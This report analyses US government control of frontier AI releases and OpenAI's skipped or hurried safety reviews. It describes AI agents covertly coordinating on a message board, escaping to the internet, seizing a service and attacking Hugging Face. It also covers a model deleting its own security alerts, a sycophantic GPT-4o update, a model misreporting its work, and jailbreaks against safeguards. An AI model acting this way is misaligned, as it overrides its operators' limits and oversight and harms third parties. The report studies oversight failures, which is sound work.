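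A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It may also work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access so they can strengthen their defences. Under the order, the NSA director decides only how to classify the model. If officials are still worried after the 30 days, the order gives them no power to delay its release.

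Trump also specified that this part of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, so a developer that skips the process doesn't violate the order.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the framework by 4 August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some of the tests have to be secret, because publishing the hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, such as how long officials have to respond and who tells the company the result.

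The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It also notes that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish the criteria. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The extra step would take time, but these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money.

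The order is also narrow. A test of hacking ability might not catch the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, including the model's misreporting of its own work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Trump administration imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any such requirement for new models. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, with extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to the government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the process that followed inside the administration as "frenzied".

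David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and concludes that the facts are unclear. An independent technical body could have tested the claim and published its findings, but neither side was required to wait for them.

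On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the letter required a licence for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, to use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

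Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Lutnick had left the company little choice, though he had not ordered a worldwide shutdown.

Lutnick signed the suspension letter, so it was clearer who had made the decision than it is for most releases. But Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

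Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier models, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks. This is a fair objection to withdrawing a model over any flaw, however minor, but it is less persuasive if the flaw was as serious as Sacks claimed. If there had been a published threshold for how much harm a jailbreak must enable before a model is withdrawn, the two sides could have argued about whether this one met it.

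### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The bureau can do this immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called sending one to Anthropic unprecedented.

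Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the regulation is an odd basis for excluding a civilian from a country such as Canada. Commerce didn't say in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

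The larger legal problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over the model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers in the United States. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it.

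Commerce could reply that a model's answers leak the technology, because a competitor can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the responses. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the country don't cover that version.

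Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought its authority was at least plausible because the regulations define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers might qualify. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted existing law covered it.

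A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the dispute had resolved whether access to a model is an export. The government could therefore make the same argument about another model.

### How Lutnick ended the suspension

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he decided that Mythos 5 had adequate safeguards for a list of "trusted partners", and removed the licence requirement for them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to vetted American organizations.

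Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. He used the word "approve" although the government had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier. Technically, he had only removed a licence requirement, but in practice the public got Fable back when he agreed.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide* reports that Anthropic also committed to giving government partners early access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas. The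 order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave officials some influence over Anthropic's later releases even though Congress had not passed a licensing law.

Anthropic added a classifier, a filter that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the federal test centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had considered inadequate. The testers could advise Lutnick, but he had the authority to decide.

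### The customer-by-customer preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that officials wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. She described this as the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

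The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was not a licence requirement like the one Lutnick had sent Anthropic. The closest thing to a legal basis was Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. But this was voluntary, and officials didn't finalise the framework until August.

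OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. It had just seen a rival lose access to two models, so even without an explicit threat, it had good reason to think that refusing might lead to something worse than a delay.

For customers, the arrangement worked like a rule requiring prior approval. If officials rejected or ignored a hospital's request, the hospital would have had trouble challenging the result, because there was no published standard to cite and OpenAI had formally made the decision to withhold access.

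Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like the government picking the customers. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Both objections have some merit, because officials who choose customers can favour their allies, even if they started with a real worry about hacking.

The end of the restriction on GPT-5.6 is harder to attribute than the end of the one on Fable. Lutnick signed both the letter imposing the Anthropic controls and the letter lifting them. OpenAI's preview rested on an understanding between the company and two offices, so there was no order to withdraw. An informal arrangement is quick and leaves room for compromise, but outsiders have difficulty finding out when it ended or who ended it.

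### What Congress has considered

Anthropic objected to how Lutnick used his power, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments. It wants Congress to create a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein similarly argues that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) focuses on the lack of proportionate remedies. In the Fable dispute, for example, a regulator with more options might have required Anthropic to block the Amazon technique within three days, or restricted Fable's cyber features while leaving it available for translation and bookkeeping. Lutnick's export letter instead covered every use of the model by a foreign national.

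Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office.

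A working off switch is essential and may be hard to build for a model that runs in many data centres, but Anthropic had one in June, when it disabled Fable within hours. The harder problem was deciding who could order the company to disable a model, on what evidence and for how long. In November, Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, called on Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly and promised that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI risks.

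## Safety reviews that were skipped, hurried or overruled

A safety review protects people only if it takes place, has enough time and can change the outcome. OpenAI has reportedly failed to meet each of these conditions at times. Its record isn't necessarily worse than its rivals', because the public knows more about its reviews, partly from former executives and directors who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

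In some of these cases, people with authority looked at the evidence and made the wrong decision. In others, a model was released without a ruling from the body responsible for it. Better tests can help prevent the first kind of failure, but they don't help when a model is released before the results are in.

| Case | What reviewers advised | Who decided | Default outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
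| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nothing, as far as is known | Apparently Microsoft | Wait for approval, on paper | The test went ahead |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Unknown | Disputed | Depends on whether it was exempt | Accounts conflict |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Not published | Chief executive or a designee, under the rules | In practice, launch on the planned date | Released on schedule |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers had doubts | OpenAI, with no person named | Not published | Released, then withdrawn within days |
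| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse were sufficient | Chief executive or a designee, under the rules | Wait until safeguards are sufficient | Released, with compliance disputed |

### The GPT-4 test in India

By late 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. That winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that the joint board had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

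Around the same time, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's formal approval. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not mention this at a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors. One independent director heard about it in a hallway conversation afterwards.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same account of the enhancements and the test. Both are short summaries, apparently of the same reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither explains why Microsoft went ahead. Its staff may have thought a limited test didn't count as a deployment, or may have known they needed approval and ignored the rule.

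If the joint board had to approve a test beforehand, Microsoft was supposed to wait for that approval. But Microsoft already had the model, and its engineers could evidently start the test without the board. OpenAI could have made the rule much stronger by keeping the model until the board had signed. There is no sign that the board ever judged whether the test was safe, and it had no chance to stop the test, even if nobody was harmed.

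OpenAI's directors couldn't make up for a gap in safety review if nobody told them about it. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board until November 2023, testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping directors informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial.

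Shivon Zilis, another former director, described a similar problem with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony is weaker evidence of a skipped review, because it does not show that the directors had a right to approve the launch. But directors who learn about a product only after its release can't ask beforehand whether anyone tested it properly.

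### Who could exempt a model from the joint board

Mira Murati testified that while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that a later model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. In her video deposition, which the jury saw in May 2026, a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "No." TechYes (2026) reports that after talking to Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

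In this account, Altman claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted the model, not that he could exempt it himself. If the lawyers had that power, Murati needed a ruling from Kwon, and Altman's word was only a report of one. If the joint board decided which models it reviewed, even a ruling from the lawyers would not have been enough, because Microsoft also had a stake in the board. The public accounts don't establish who had the authority to exempt the model.

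That uncertainty makes a false claim of exemption easier to believe. An engineer told that "legal says we're fine" may not know whether legal can grant an exemption. A short written exemption, signed by the person with authority to grant it and sent to the joint board, would have let Murati check the claim quickly.

Murati testified under oath, but this is one person's account, and she has since co-founded a rival AI company. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to explain more fully why they fired him, so she does not seem to have been simply looking for reasons to get rid of him.

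Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. If this was the model Murati described, his account is hard to reconcile with hers, because she appears to have sent the model to the joint board anyway. If she did, Altman's alleged statement nearly caused a skipped review, and she prevented it with a phone call or message that no rule required.

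Molo described his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming Molo could prove his facts, so his answer isn't evidence that the review was skipped. But he was right to separate the board's conduct from the model's safety, because a company that skips a review learns nothing about the model that it could use next time, even if the model is safe.

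After OpenAI's directors fired and reinstated Altman in November 2023, two independent directors resigned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's readiness team, worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". She also saw the company focus less on research and more on products. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, and she left. These changes would have left fewer people likely to notice if OpenAI had skipped another review, though they don't prove that it did.

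OpenAI's current rules are clearer on exemptions. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises on releases, but in ambiguous cases it decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, so an executive who wanted to avoid a review in such a case would now need its agreement.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after adopting its first Preparedness Framework. In the Washington Post that July, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). Their anonymous sources said that leaders had already set the launch date and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

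OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that staff had completed the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them. So the two sides largely agreed that time had been short, but disagreed about whether this had made the review worse.

In August 2024, OpenAI published results that rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Its framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium or below, so there is no clear evidence that the rush let a prohibited model through. But the ratings came from the same tests that employees said they had hurried, and testers given one week may miss an ability they would find in four.

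It matters more whether a bad result could have delayed the launch. Suppose the model had done unexpectedly well at planning a cyberattack on the fifth day of testing. Staff would have had to repeat the test, try other prompts and perhaps bring in an outside specialist, which could easily have taken two more weeks. Someone would then have had to tell the chief executive to cancel an event the whole company was preparing for. He could do that under the formal rule, but in practice the default was to launch.

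Nobody has published what the SAG recommended, so it is not known whether an executive overrode its advice. Staff finished their tests and OpenAI had a rule for who decided, so the decision was not missing, as it was in the India test. At worst, OpenAI made the decision on weaker evidence than it should have had.

Four days after the announcement, Jan Leike, who had just left his job leading OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Leike was describing several years at the company, and the quoted line does not mention GPT-4o. His criticism is consistent with what the anonymous employees said, but it is not another firsthand account of that week of testing.

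### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's post-mortem published on 2 May, explained what reviewers had known before the release.

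The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare how they respond, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt its behaviour was slightly off.

None of the automated tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests could even have hidden the problem, because people often enjoy flattery, at least at first. The testers had noticed a change in the model's tone but had not clearly identified what was wrong, so they had no measurements to support their concern, unlike the other results.

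OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. "Overruled" may be slightly too strong, since the post-mortem does not describe a formal recommendation to stop. But people whose job was to try the model raised a concern, and the company considered it and went ahead. This is the clearest bad decision among the cases here, and the best established, because the company described its own mistake.

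Training was part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company was therefore using users' approval both to train the model and to judge the result. The expert testers provided the only check that didn't depend on whether ordinary users were pleased.

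Withdrawing the update took about a day, but it could not undo any conversations that people in distress had already had with the flattering version over the weekend.

In response, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try updates early.

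OpenAI's new commitment changed the standard of evidence, because a tester's concern can now count without a failing score. The company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its own work, fits the commitment, though it could have had other reasons. But the post-mortem identifies the decision-maker only as "we". It doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch if a tester reports that a model feels wrong and the product team disagrees.

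The Preparedness Framework probably wouldn't have settled whether to release the update either. OpenAI had published the current version nine days earlier, but flattery falls outside the three areas the framework tracks, so the more detailed procedure for deciding on a release may not have applied.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's own rules

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether OpenAI had to do a review at all. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first launch with that rating. The company's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment among its requirements for large-scale internal use of such a model. On 10 February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI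 of leaving out those safeguards.

OpenAI answered that the requirement didn't apply. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

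This reading has some basis. In the framework's table of risks, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in the entry for High cybersecurity. It warns that a model with both abilities could get around the company's monitoring and so make every other risk harder to track. If the misalignment safeguards address only that danger, it makes sense to require them only for models with both abilities.

But the phrase appears in the column describing the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

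In a separate table, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. Read literally, this covers GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it is autonomous. OpenAI could reply that the passage is about autonomous models and only lists a "potential response". It could add that the literal reading would also have covered its earlier models rated High in biology, which suggests it never intended the rule to be so broad.

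The other passage is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists arguments that safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate, and the first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Staff can therefore argue a lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, with evidence that the SAG can examine. OpenAI instead treated it as a reason the report wasn't needed. On balance, the critics' reading is better, though the passages are drafted poorly enough that OpenAI could have reached its own reading in good faith.

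### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on tests of related abilities instead. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the conclusion. As far as the public record shows, then, OpenAI did not override its advisers on this point.

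The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for the previous model, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then finished the task. The US government's test centre reported that the model kept making progress over tens of hours. However, it solved none of the realistic multi-stage attacks in a separate set from the security firm Irregular.

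Apollo Research tested how well the model could sabotage AI research. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on average, counting its best result in ten attempts, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo had instructed it to commit the sabotage in short, simple exercises, so the score measures what the model can do when asked, not what it would choose to do. The model rarely acted deceptively on its own. But Apollo thought the results might weaken arguments that a model is safe because it cannot cause harm, and OpenAI had used an argument of this kind to justify omitting the safeguards.

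OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. It couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but it concluded that the model lacked it. Applying the same caution to both would have required the disputed safeguards even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

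That would have caused a problem for the launch. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of such models for about five months, but only after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The choice between the two readings may have determined whether OpenAI could keep using the model widely inside the company without more work.

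The SAG found the safeguards against malicious users sufficient, although testers had found ways around one important component. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many different harmful requests, and found six complete ones. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. It got a prohibited answer to about 78% of the requests in a test set when given up to 200 attempts.

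OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks were not "blocking" and that it would fix them later. It argued that it had other protections, including account bans and monitoring, and that finding a jailbreak took considerable effort. Releasing the model was not obviously wrong, but the system card does not identify who decided which failures should block a launch.

### An interpretation published on launch day

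OpenAI wrote the requirement, judged whether it applied, and explained its interpretation in the same document that announced the release, so nobody outside the company could object before the launch. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first. This would have taken little effort. A dated note in January, approved by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and open to comment, would have been much more convincing than an explanation in the safety report for the first model affected.

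The framework does not clearly assign the power to interpret it. The SAG rules on whether a model is covered, and leadership approves amendments. OpenAI's note was somewhere between a coverage ruling and an amendment, because OpenAI accepted that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex but narrowed what the framework required. If the note was an amendment, leadership should have approved it through the usual process. If it was only an explanation, there may have been no formal decision.

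The distinction has legal consequences because California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own rules and change them as needed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

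Experts raised the same requirement again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some doubted whether the company had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place for its internal models. The breach doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rules with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because it involved other, more capable models. But it made the narrow interpretation look much less prudent, since OpenAI had considered it premature to address the danger that a capable model would act against its developer during internal use.

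A related dispute followed in September. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project now alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year.

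OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and it had published results under the Preparedness Framework for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. But that framework has no separate category for loss of control, so the results can't simply replace the missing tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers but failed to publish them. Or it may never have assigned them, in which case it released Astra without completing a review it had promised four months earlier.

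## Warnings that nobody was required to act on

Someone has to approve or reject a planned release by a set date, but testing often has no such deadline, so staff can notice a problem without anyone having to decide what to do about it. In late May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools) doing things they weren't allowed to do. On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents.

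The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The model most responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so there was no launch decision that would have brought the matter to the chief executive.

On 26 August OpenAI published a long account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and a shorter one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the staff's part in these events comes from them.

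| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of it | No response described |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call responders, who found the agents' message board | Responders advised that the test could continue |
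| 4–5 July | A shared service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Responders and the leaders in charge of them | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Not published | Restarted the tests, with no approver named |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI knew of the breach but not its source | Asked whether its own data was affected |
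| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents | Responders, then executives | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

### What one team saw in May

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a service that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own. The service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some of them had also gained access to the internet.

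An internal team noticed some of this around that time. Neither of OpenAI's accounts identifies the team or describes what it did next. Its members may have told a manager, filed a bug report or gone back to work. Any of these would have been normal if they had no instructions about which behaviour to report and to whom.

In August the technical report described a plan to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. That suggests OpenAI had no adequate definition in May.

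The company also had a less obvious warning in its test results. The agent that started the message board had a task it couldn't complete with the files it had. After the breach, OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

Researchers at METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, though some of the unsolved tasks may only have been very hard. OpenAI could have counted its unsolved tasks before July, and someone assigned to check them might have removed the broken ones.

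### The advice on 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared service. The next day, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required".

The responders had much better evidence than the team had in May, and they could have stopped a particular run two weeks before the attack. They might have let it continue because a network scan that would be alarming in an office can look like the test working as intended during a hacking test.

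OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the responders could stop a run themselves or only advise. If they could stop it, they made the wrong decision. If they could only advise, someone else had to decide, and the technical report doesn't identify who that was or mention whether that person received the advice. Either way, the run continued by default. Neither account mentions a rule requiring the responders to tell anyone more senior or to check again the next day.

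### The restart on 7 July

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. The responders could therefore act quickly when they recognized a serious security breach.

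OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the breach. But its on-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, and another of its teams had seen activity on it in May.

This probably affected how they handled the breach. They treated it as a software flaw, repaired the flaw that had let the agents take control, reported it to the developer and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. If the leaders had known that agents had been passing notes for eight weeks and had repeatedly got onto the internet, they would have had good reason to expect the agents to look for another way in. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

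The restart was arguably a worse mistake than the advice on 27 June, because by then OpenAI had already stopped the tests and could have kept them off for another week without losing much. The shorter account reports only that the tests "resumed" once the repairs were in place, without identifying who approved the restart or what that person had to check.

OpenAI could have required the head of research to ask every team that worked with the agents about anything unusual before approving the restart in writing. The May team and the June responders would then have had a way to report what they knew. She might still have approved the restart, but she would have known about the message board.

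### The attack and the week after it

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and staff or software can read it. One agent wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized". Another called what it saw on the message board "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. These were the plainest warnings, but OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for written reasoning in these tests.

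OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be a little generous, because OpenAI studied this incident to improve how well its monitors catch such behaviour. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that software that can spot bad behaviour in one agent's record may not produce useful alerts across millions of records.

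Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Evidently nobody involved had connected the attack with OpenAI's own hacking tests, although OpenAI had found agents taking over one of its services less than two weeks earlier.

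On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI back to the agents. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved, and the public learned of this the next day.

Even then, OpenAI took more than a week to stop everything. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed, though by then everyone involved presumably wanted the models off. A company that has never practised a full shutdown may not know where all the copies of a model are running.

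Küsters thinks the EU's AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market.

### Whether staff understood what they saw

A named decision owner might have changed little if nobody understood the warnings. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up under the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the engineers had passed on a report that made the activity sound harmless, the person in charge would probably have let the run continue.

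This is a convincing explanation for May. OpenAI's researchers were used to models cheating on tests, and a note from one agent asking for a file could easily have looked like a curiosity. It is less convincing for 27 June, when responders had identified the message board and the route into the network. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken over a service.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on whether the company should have responded sooner. In the shorter one, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a failure. The technical report says "could have" instead, which admits only that a better response was possible.

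Not For Private Gain argues that the details strongly suggest the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. It quotes an OpenAI employee who said "related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The attack does seem "avoidable", since leaving the tests off after 5 July would have prevented it. Whether it was "foreseeable" is harder to judge. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. Its staff could have predicted that agents would try to get onto the internet again without predicting that 700 of them would attack another company.

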